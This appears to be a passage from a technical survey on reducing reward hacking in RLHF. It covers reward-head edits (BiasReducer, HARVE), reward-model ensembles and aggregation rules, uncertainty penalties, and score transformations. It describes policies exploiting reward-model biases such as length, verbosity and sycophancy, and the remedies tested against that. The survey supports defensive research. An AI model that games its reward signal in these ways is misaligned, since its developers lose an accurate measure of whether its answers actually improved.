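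*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when zero covariance makes the group means equal, a linear score can still carry information about how pairs rank. If three short responses score 0, 0 and 3 and three long ones all score 1, both groups average 1, yet the long response scores higher in six of the nine possible pairings. The covariance also pools responses across prompts, a weakness it shares with ODIN's correlation term.

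### Learning the attributes

The edit requires a z for each attribute. *BiasReducer* uses seven attributes, which are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It then trains a small encoder and decoder on 53,678 pairs from a public preference dataset, with another 13,172 for validation, while keeping the reward model fixed.

The encoder and decoder resemble the sparse autoencoders that SteerRM uses, but they work on the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The encoder turns this difference into K numbers, and an unusually large share of them stay active (128 of 256 for RM-Mistral-7B).

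Reconstruction alone doesn't determine which of the K numbers represents length, so the training loss has three more terms. The first encourages the length coordinate to track the difference in word count more closely than any other coordinate. The second uses responses rewritten to be longer or shorter to fix which direction means "longer". The third reserves a spare coordinate for changes common to all the rewrites, which keeps side effects of rewriting out of the named attributes. There are no rewrites for hedging, so its coordinate relies on the text measurement alone.

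On held-out data, the coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with the attributes they were meant to track, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates of an encoder trained without the extra terms. But a correlation of 0.55 means that a coordinate shares only about 30% of its variance with the measured attribute, so the edit for "sycophancy" may remove a good deal besides sycophancy.

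### Setting the strength and choosing the edits

For each attribute, the procedure tries twelve values of λ from 0.125 to 2. It discards any that lower accuracy on the validation pairs by more than two percentage points, and from the rest takes the one that changes the scores most. The change in a response's score is

r′ − r = −λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] (C · h)

which grows in proportion to λ, so the rule always picks the largest value within the accuracy budget. It doesn't stop at λ = 1, where the covariance is zero. In the two-dimensional example, the original head ranks three of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong response properly, and the head at λ = 1 ranks all four properly. The rule would nevertheless choose 1.25, which is back to three of four and penalises length.

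The budget also depends on the labels. If annotators in the source data tended to prefer long answers, removing length from the score lowers measured accuracy, so the budget stops the edit early.

The bank of edits can then be used on any new dataset, even one without preference labels. The procedure ranks the attributes by the covariance between the attribute and the original score on the new responses, and separately by how much the attribute's edit would change those responses' scores. It adds the two ranks and puts the attribute with the lowest total first. The single-edit version, BiasReducer-S, applies only the top attribute's edit. BiasReducer-M applies up to four edits in ranked order, reducing λ if the combined loss of accuracy would exceed two points.

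For one 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, this procedure ranked sycophancy first on one benchmark and length first on another, where it applied the length edit at λ = 1.5. The edits chosen by BiasReducer-M included the most effective single edit in 30 of 35 combinations of reward model and bias type, while picking four of the seven edits at random would be expected to include it in 20. With a sample of 100 response pairs, BiasReducer-S chose the same attribute as it did with the full dataset 89% of the time.

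In an RLHF run, a developer could make this selection from the starting policy's own responses. But the head then stays fixed while the policy changes, and an attribute that hardly varied in those responses may matter later.

### Gains on three benchmarks

The team tested five reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of response pairs. RM-Bench-Hard contains the hard pairs from RM-Bench. Arena-StyleConflict has 1,000 pairs in which human voters preferred one response to another that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial biases, including length, an authoritative tone and flattery. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

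| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Further training with RRM's added pairs | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Further training on attribute rewrites | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| BiasReducer-S | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer-M | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

BiasReducer-M improved on the original models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Much of the 18.0-point gain came from RM-Mistral-7B, which rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, while the other four models gained 13.5 points on average. On JudgeBiasBench, further training with RRM's pairs did better than both edits for two of the five models.

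These benchmarks can't distinguish a reward model that ignores style from one that penalises it. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. RM-Bench-Hard has a similar weakness, which SteerRM's comparison exposed by including easy pairs. *BiasReducer* reports no results for easy pairs. The two-point budget limits the damage on ordinary preference data, but the strength rule favours overcorrection. The single edit to InternLM2-7B gained 4.3 points on Arena-StyleConflict with λ fixed at 1, and 16.3 with the strength the rule chose. For GRM-8B, the budget instead limited the gain on RM-Bench-Hard to 9.2 points, compared with 22.8 at λ = 1.

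The choice of direction matters more than any other part of the method. An obvious alternative to C is the vector that the decoder adds to the reconstruction when an attribute's coordinate is active. Editing along that vector for the same attributes reduced the single-edit gains from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the remaining gain came from the smallest reward model.

If z were a linear function of the hidden state, z = e · h, then C would equal Σe, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. Multiplying by Σ turns the direction towards the features that vary most across real responses, including those that usually accompany the attribute. The decoder vector isn't multiplied by Σ and may barely overlap with w, in which case removing it changes few scores. This suggests that the covariance direction works better on these benchmarks partly because it removes other features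 along with the named attribute, possibly including signs of quality.

The team also tried estimating C from the differences between paired responses, which cancel whatever the two share because of the prompt. These differences are closer to what GRPO uses, but with this estimate the single edit gained 2.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard and lost slightly on the other two benchmarks.

### HARVE and edits from labelled failures

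An overlapping team had already edited reward heads in a simpler way in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026). They started from pairs of responses, a sound "gold" one and a "hacked" one with a single planted fault, such as an invented court case or a missing legal caveat. Lawyers wrote or revised the questions and gold answers, and a language model planted the faults while barely changing the length.

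For each reward model, they picked the three or four kinds of fault that it handled worst. Each kind had 18 to 20 training pairs, and they kept only those in which the reward model preferred the hacked response, sometimes as few as three. The average hidden-state difference between hacked and gold responses gives one direction per kind of fault. HARVE then removes from w its component in the whole subspace that these directions span:

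w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto that subspace. The developer has to know in advance which faults to target and have labelled examples of them. *BiasReducer* also starts from a fixed list of attributes, but it can choose among them for a new dataset without labels.

Liu, Bo and colleagues argue for keeping only the fooled pairs because the resulting directions align better with w, with an average cosine of 0.24 instead of −0.05. Some of that increase follows from the selection itself. A pair fools the reward model exactly when w · (h_hacked − h_gold) is positive, so the average difference over fooled pairs must have a positive dot product with w. At α = 1 the edit reduces the average reward gap over these pairs to zero, and a larger α puts the gold response ahead on average. The selected α exceeded 1 for all eight reward models tested and reached 2.5 for RM-Mistral-7B.

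Accuracy on the targeted faults rose by 21.1 points on average. The paper's text reports improvement on the untargeted faults for all eight models, but its results table shows small declines for three, the largest 1.9 points. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 44.4% to 65.1%, more than the 55.4% it reached with BiasReducer-M on nearly the same test. However, Liu and colleagues chose α partly based on RM-Bench performance, so this result isn't fully independent. They didn't train a policy with the edited heads or test the heads with best-of-N.

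### Policies trained on the edited head

*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward edit, unlike an ordinary edit to a model's predictions, has to keep working while a policy is optimised against it.

*BiasReducer* first tests the edit with best-of-N, using the original and edited RM-Mistral-7B to choose from the same candidate responses. With 256 candidates from Qwen3-4B, BiasReducer-M reduced the average length of the chosen response from 265 words to 228, and the share that an AI evaluator judged needlessly verbose fell from 65% to 59%. With candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average length fell from 267 words to 225 and the verbose share from 74% to 62%. Quality hardly changed with either model.

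They then trained each of the two policies twice with GRPO on prompts from Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. One run used the original RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, and the other used its BiasReducer-M version. Both runs had the same starting weights, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds, the policies answered 100 held-out prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10 and, in a separate prompt, marked whether it was needlessly verbose or sycophantic.

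| Policy | Training reward | Mean words | Verbose | Sycophantic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 274 | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 301 | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

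The length result is the most convincing because word counts don't depend on the evaluator and the effect has the same direction in both policies. Training on the original reward added 57 words to Qwen's average answer, and training on the edited one added 11. The edit therefore prevented about four fifths of the growth, a far larger share than Shinoda and colleagues' neuron edit did under DPO. Best-of-N predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, since the effect was larger for Llama under best-of-N (42 words, against 37 for Qwen) and larger for Qwen under GRPO (46 words, against 27 for Llama).

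Slower learning can't explain all of these results, because a policy that had only moved less would end up between the starting policy and the one trained on the original reward. Llama finished below its starting level on length, verbosity and sycophancy, and Qwen finished with a higher quality rating than either of those policies. Llama's shorter answers would also fit an edited reward that penalises length, which the strength rule allows. Qwen's verbosity still ended five points above where it started, so for that policy the edit reduced the growth in verbosity but didn't eliminate it.

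The evidence on sycophancy is much weaker. Rates of 8% and 4% on 100 prompts differ by four responses. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval for the difference of −3 to 11 percentage points. The section on testing whether the change reached the policy gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of this size. Llama's difference is eight responses, with an interval of about 1 to 15 points. For Qwen's verbosity, the interval is about 3 to 29 points.

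These intervals account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Training again with a different random seed might give different policies, but the paper reports no repeated GRPO runs. Its appendix lists seeds 0 and 1 under the settings for learning and applying the edits. The paper also doesn't report the trained policies' KL divergence from the initial policy, so readers can't compare policies at equal distance from it.

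The team trained a policy with only one reward model, the one that had gained most on two of the three benchmarks. GRM-3B might produce a much smaller change in a policy, since its accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose by only 7.4 points, compared with 35.8 for the model used. The team trained no policy with a plain length penalty or with the RRM-style reward model, so the experiment shows that the edited head changed behaviour but not that it did so better than a simpler correction. The experiment also can't show which edit produced which change, because BiasReducer-M combines several.

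The evaluator also marked a third attribute, unsupported confidence, but the paper gives no results for it. Those results would help show whether the edit caused the kind of bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

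## Combining several reward models and penalising uncertainty

Combining several reward models relies on them making different mistakes, so that a response that exploits one scores poorly with the others. Unlike editing a reward model's activations or head, it doesn't require identifying a specific flaw first, such as a bias towards length or flattery. The reward models form an ensemble, and each one is called a member. Every member scores the same response, and an aggregation rule combines the scores into the one number that the trainer receives.

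### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. For k members with scores r₁ to r_k, and m for their average, the combined reward R is:

Mean: R = m

Minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

Variance penalty: R = m − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i − m)²

The constant λ sets how much reward a response loses when the members disagree about it. The table applies the rules to three responses scored by four members. A is a good answer, B is a bad answer that one member wrongly scores highly, and C has a flaw that all four reward.

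| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| B | 3.0, 0.2, 1.4, 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because one score of 3.0 outweighs the lower scores from the other models. The minimum ranks A above B, as does the variance penalty at any λ above about 0.34. All three rules rank C first. If the three responses form a GRPO group, C's advantage is +1.32 under the mean, +1.29 under the minimum and +1.40 under the variance penalty. The two conservative rules push the policy away from B more than from A, but they push it towards C about as hard as the mean does.

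The minimum score across the reward models never overestimates a response as long as at least one model doesn't. But a single model that scores a good response too low is enough to give it a low reward.

Both conservative rules also need the members' scores to be comparable. The preference loss stays the same if a constant is added to all of a member's scores for a prompt, so each member can have a different offset. Suppose the first member's scores for this prompt are all 10 points lower. Its score is then the lowest for every response, so the minimum follows its ranking alone and picks B, the response it overrates. The variance penalty also picks B, while the mean's ranking stays the same. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the training loss, which pulls the average of the two scores in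 each pair towards zero. A developer who combines ready-made reward models can instead subtract each member's average score over the responses to the same prompt. Standardising each member's scores over a whole dataset isn't enough, because the offsets can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Five seeds under best-of-N and PPO

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models trained on the same preference data with the same hyperparameters. Only the random seed differed, which changed the reward head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The trained models ranked 60% to 75% of validation pairs correctly. The labels came from a gold reward model, which also scored the results.

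Best-of-N sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models trained on clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain reached about 75%. Using the mean still led to overoptimisation with these noisy labels, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

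Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate with PPO. Over 3,000 steps, the two conservative rules only reduced it when used without a KL penalty, but eliminated it when combined with a small one (coefficient 0.01). With noisy labels, the mean performed best at a coefficient of 0.1. A developer who had tested the ensemble only with best-of-N would have concluded that the KL penalty was unnecessary.

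How much the members disagree during PPO suggests why the rules differ. When the policy trained on the mean score with clean labels, the variance of the members' scores almost tripled. With noisy labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Coste and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever member overestimates the reward.

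Increasing the ensemble from three members to four gave a noticeable improvement, but adding a fifth gave little. Ensembles also helped when the members had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. The main PPO results are averages over three training runs, while most of the other results come from a single run.

The design favours ensembles in one respect, because flipped labels add noise without teaching the members a consistent wrong preference. If human annotators tend to choose longer answers, however, every member trained on their labels can learn to reward length, and training with five different seeds won't make the members disagree about it.

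### Pretraining seeds and the flaws that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues used human-annotated data and varied the ensemble members more, changing the random seed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful dialogue, and summarising news without factual errors.

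The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both Reddit summaries and dialogue and at every model size. A model's chosen response scored much higher under models that shared its pretraining seed than under models that didn't, and this gap remained in larger models. During PPO, the reward models also increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's new summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

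The team then trained policies with PPO on ensembles of five reward models. In one kind of ensemble, the members came from five pretraining seeds. In the other, they shared one pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The team scored the outputs with a larger reward model. Because that model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, the team also used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare each policy's outputs with those of its starting model. To compare policies fairly at a given KL divergence, they trained a separate policy almost to convergence for each KL coefficient. Coste and colleagues had instead tracked reward and KL divergence during each run, when a policy may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its current KL divergence.

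Both kinds of ensemble outperformed single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better. Ensembles also gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than the KL penalty alone. Taking the minimum score did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, which conflicts with the minimum's good results in the study by Coste and colleagues. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum fails when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated, because it uses only one score.

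Some flaws survived in every ensemble. Policies trained for helpful dialogue overused formulaic answer formats. Policies trained for summary quality wrote overly long summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short ones, perhaps because a short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. All the members rewarded these habits, so aggregating their scores could not correct them. Varying the pretraining seed reduces the number of shared errors, but the members still learn from the same preference labels and the same kind of pretraining text.

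### Shared encoders and averaged weights

Five separate reward models need five times the memory of one and five forward passes for every response. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, kept one encoder, the part of the network that produces the last hidden state h, and gave it several reward heads:

r_i(x, y) = w_i · h(x, y)

The reward was the lowest score from three heads on a shared encoder. Each additional head adds only one weight vector, and a single forward pass computes all the scores. The experiments used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained for 15 epochs of PPO, reward models of the same size, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Averaged over three seeds, the policy trained with the shared encoder reached about the same gold score as one trained with three separate reward models, while PPO with a single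 reward model overoptimised. The shared model needed one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate reward model.

The choice of rule matters more for linear heads on a shared encoder than for separate models. The average of w₁ · h, w₂ · h and w₃ · h is the dot product of h with the average weight vector, so the mean of several heads is equivalent to a single head. Only a rule that isn't linear in the scores, such as the minimum or the variance penalty, can behave differently from a single head. The heads also share the encoder's errors. If the encoder produces the same hidden state for a correct proof and a subtly broken one, no head can score them differently.

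Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between these two designs. All members share one frozen network, but each adds its own small trainable matrices inside the layers, so their hidden states can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models with specialised expert subnetworks, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

Weight averaging avoids the extra computation of scoring with several models. In WARM (weight averaged reward models), Ramé and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models under different conditions and average their parameters into a single network. According to *UMM-RM*, this improves reliability on unfamiliar data. Averaging makes sense only if a given weight plays a similar role in every model, so they all normally start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight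 averaging had used only fine-tuning seeds, so it doesn't benefit from the pretraining diversity that helped most in their experiments. Merging also leaves a single score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores or measure disagreement between them.

### The effective number of members

How much an ensemble helps depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Let e_j be member j's error, the difference between its score and the true quality once any constant offset for the prompt is gone. Suppose there are J members, each error has variance σ², and pairs of errors have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

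Var(ē) = (1/J²) [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The number of independent members that would give the same variance is therefore

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 4 members | 8 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
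| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At ρ = 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2. The four reduce the typical error by 21%, whereas four independent members would halve it. Replacing one of the four correlated members with a reward model that makes different mistakes would help more than adding four more of the same kind.

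Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this variance to best-of-N selection. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected amount by which the mean score overstates the chosen response's quality is at most

√(2v log N)

apart from a constant offset for the prompt. An ensemble divides v by J_eff, so the bound stays the same if log N grows by that factor. With 1.6 effective members, choosing among 256 responses gives the same bound as one reward model choosing among 32. The ensemble delays overoptimisation but doesn't impose a ceiling on it. The bound also doesn't cover a policy that keeps training against the ensemble, because the policy can move towards responses on which the errors are larger.

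Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee a low ρ. Afrin and Shihab cite Kohli (2026), who found that the verdicts of nine language-model judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u_j that belongs to that member alone. If these parts are independent of one another,

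Variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response, the same quantity that the variance penalty subtracts. The shared part does not appear in the second formula. Take four members with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Their disagreement is only 0.075, but their average error has a variance of 1.025. Four others with no shared error and Var(u) = 2 disagree twenty times as much, at 1.5, yet the variance of their average error is only 0.5. Low disagreement can therefore accompany the less accurate ensemble.

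No statistic computed from the scores can solve this. Response C would score about 2 whether its quality were 2 and the members were right, or its quality were 0 and they all overrated it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by showing that adding any amount to a response's quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a checked answer or a person's verdict, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

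Coste and colleagues found that variance grew slowly under the penalty, and this result has the same limitation. It shows that the policy avoided responses on which the ensemble members disagreed, but only the gold score could show whether avoiding them led to better responses.

### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured these quantities in August 2026 with public reward models. One audit used three DeBERTa models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, and treated a held-out Llama-based reward model as the measure of quality. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the ensemble chose one. An ensemble of Gemma, Mistral and two DeBERTa models was equivalent to 1.56 independent members on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. Moving from one DeBERTa model to this ensemble of four reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality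 from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These comparisons also change which models are in the ensemble, so they can't isolate the effect of its size.

The figure of about 1.5 may be too low, because random error in the held-out judge enters every member's measured error and so looks like error the members share. If the true effective number were 2, a judge whose noise had half the variance of a member's error would reduce the estimate to 1.5. A judge that shared the members' flaws would hide them and bias the estimate upward. Choosing a better judge isn't easy, because held-out reward models can disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K mathematics questions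 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

The other audit used GSM8K, where a program can check the final answer, and tested every subset of the five reward models. The subsets chose among 32 responses from a 360-million-parameter model. The table gives the results for all five reward models together on 120 test questions.

| Aggregation rule | Questions with a correct choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 | 7.5% |
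| CARE, which models shared errors statistically | 11 | 9.2% |
| Mean | 12 | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% |
| Variance penalty | 13 | 10.8% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 | 10.8% |

The mean and the three rules above it differ by one question, and no rule was statistically distinguishable from the mean. A selector that always found a correct response when one existed would have scored about 37%. All the rules fell far short of that, and the choice between them made little difference. The scores were also low because only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct.

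Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all possible subsets of each size. It also reduced the overstatement of quality by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Because the ensemble reduced overstatement by a clear margin but improved the choices only slightly, a developer who tracks only the gap between the ensemble's score and an outside measure could overestimate how much the responses have improved.

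Afrin and Shihab also trained policies in a pilot, but it didn't test an ensemble as a reward for online training. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the ensemble's mean to label the pairs. One condition used the prompts on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, and the other used random prompts. Across three seeds, choosing by disagreement raised a held-out judge's score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot doesn't show whether choosing by disagreement helps. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that choosing a reward model's training data by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing it at random.

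### Reward models that output a distribution

A single network can also report uncertainty if it predicts a probability distribution over rewards instead of one score. Hahami and colleagues, in their June 2026 paper, derive the number that such a model should pass to a policy objective with a KL penalty. They imagine an adversary who replaces the predicted distribution p with a worse one, Q, and pays for the change:

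r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards, in proportion to p(r) e^(−r/β). Substituting it back gives the effective reward

r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The three ensemble rules are special cases of this formula. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution much, so r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum across its members. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

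The table treats the four scores of response B as the distribution and compares the exact formula with the variance penalty that it implies.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact effective reward | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.34 | −3.80 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.21 | −50.60 |

At small β, the variance-penalised score falls far below 0.2, the lowest score that any member gave. This matters in practice because OpenRLHF starts the KL coefficient at 0.01. In PPO runs with that same coefficient, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, 500 times smaller than the formula's value. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's β doesn't have to equal the KL coefficient, but set them equal for simplicity. If the two are set separately, a developer still has to tune the strength of the penalty.

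The effective reward r̃ replaces r in the closed-form optimum, so the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̃/β). For an ensemble, this factor is the harmonic mean of the members' factors exp(r_i/β). Averaging the members' scores instead gives the geometric mean, which one high score can raise much more easily. The derivation also has an optimistic version, which treats the reward as evidence and averages over the uncertainty. The resulting reward, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], corresponds to the arithmetic mean and raises the reward of uncertain responses. Accounting for uncertainty therefore makes training cautious only if the developer chooses the pessimistic form.

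The distribution can come from an ensemble, but a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. A Bayesian last layer needs one forward pass and treats the reward head's weights as uncertain, with mean w̄ and covariance matrix S, so the score has mean w̄ · h and variance hᵀSh. Another option is to predict quantiles of the reward and train the policy on the lower ones, as Dorka did in 2024.

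None of these methods removes an error that all the reward models share. If longer answers won in thousands of training pairs, a Bayesian head can give long answers high scores with low estimated uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues add that the estimated variance has to track the real uncertainty, and they recommend training on labels that record how strong each preference is. Their paper is theoretical and trains no policy, so it explains how the rules relate but doesn't show that the new formula works better.

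### Conformal intervals and GRPO

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, have the reward model predict an interval for each response's reward. Their method, UARM, has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on numerical ratings to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the reward, and use the median as the score.
2. On held-out rated responses, count how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover each true rating, starting from the narrowest block.
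3. Choose the count that covers a target share of these ratings, such as 90%.
4. For a new response, use the narrowest block with that many gaps as its interval.

This calibration is a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees the target coverage without assuming a particular distribution of rewards. The guarantee holds only if new responses are statistically similar to the held-out ones. Training makes the policy's responses less similar to them, so the guarantee weakens just as overoptimisation becomes more likely. Pan and colleagues list this shift as a limitation.

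The interval's width then changes the GRPO advantage. Let n_i² be the noise variance that UARM infers from the width for response i, and let s² be the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance, with a floor just above zero. The new advantage is

A_i = [s² / (s² + n_i²)] · (r_i − mean(r)) / s

A wide interval makes the first factor small, which limits the response's influence on the update. When the target coverage is 90%, UARM computes n_i by dividing the interval's full width by 1.645. For a normal distribution, this gives twice the standard deviation, so UARM discounts uncertain responses more heavily than its own noise model implies.

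Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A useful answer scores 8, a padded and heavily formatted one scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others, the formula above lowers the padded response's advantage to about +0.19, but it also lowers the useful answer's to −0.33. This pushes the policy away from the useful answer harder than before, because the method still subtracts the unweighted mean, which the padded response has inflated, and divides by the smaller s. Subtracting a mean that gives uncertain scores less weight would address this. When the average noise in a group exceeds the observed variance, s² falls to its floor and all the advantages become almost zero, so the policy learns little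 from that group.

The experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test responses where each method's uncertainty was lowest, UARM explained more of the variance in ratings than the best competing method on three datasets: 54.3% against 52.7% on HelpSteer, 79.4% against 77.0% on UltraFeedback, and 98.5% against 95.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking and better alignment in the abstract, but they report no trained policy and leave broader tests in online RLHF to future work.

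## Reshaping the score before it reaches the policy

A developer who can read only a reward model's final score can still change how much each extra point adds to the policy's reward. Most transformations flatten the reward at high scores, so a response with an extraordinary score gets little more reward than one with a good score. Length corrections also use the response's text, and unlike the other transformations, they can change which response scores higher.

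### Clipping, centring and the sigmoid

Let r_ref be the reward model's score for a reference response to the same prompt, often one that the starting policy wrote. Four common transformations of a score r are:

Ceiling: min(r, B)

Centring: r − r_ref

Log-sigmoid: log σ(r − r_ref)

Sigmoid: σ(r − r_ref)

The table applies them with r_ref = 2 and B = 5.

| Raw score | Ceiling | Centred | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
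|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8 | −10 | −10.000 | 0.00005 |
| −3 | −3 | −5 | −5.007 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.313 | 0.731 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | −0.018 | 0.982 |
| 12 | 5 | 10 | −0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Under the sigmoid, the response that scores 6 gets a reward 0.251 higher than the one that scores 3, while the response with the suspiciously high score of 12 gets only 0.018 more than the one that scores 6. The log-sigmoid also flattens out at high scores, but it stays almost linear at low ones. Improving a terrible response from −8 to −3 raises the reward by 5 under the log-sigmoid and by 0.007 under the sigmoid, so a policy whose responses all score far below the reference learns little from the sigmoid.

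Centring on a reference score shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, so on its own it cancels in the policy update. It matters when a sigmoid is applied afterwards, because each prompt's arbitrary offset would otherwise make the sigmoid flatten in the wrong place.

### The log-sigmoid reward

The log-sigmoid reward comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They count a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). The policy they want favours responses in proportion to that probability, with β controlling how strongly:

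π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective is π_ref reweighted by exp(reward/β). If the reward is log P(good), which is log σ(r − r_ref), then at β = 1 this policy equals π_ref conditioned on the response being good.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. At β = 1, optimizing the raw scores multiplies the starting policy's probability ratio of the second response to the first by 10. Optimizing the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

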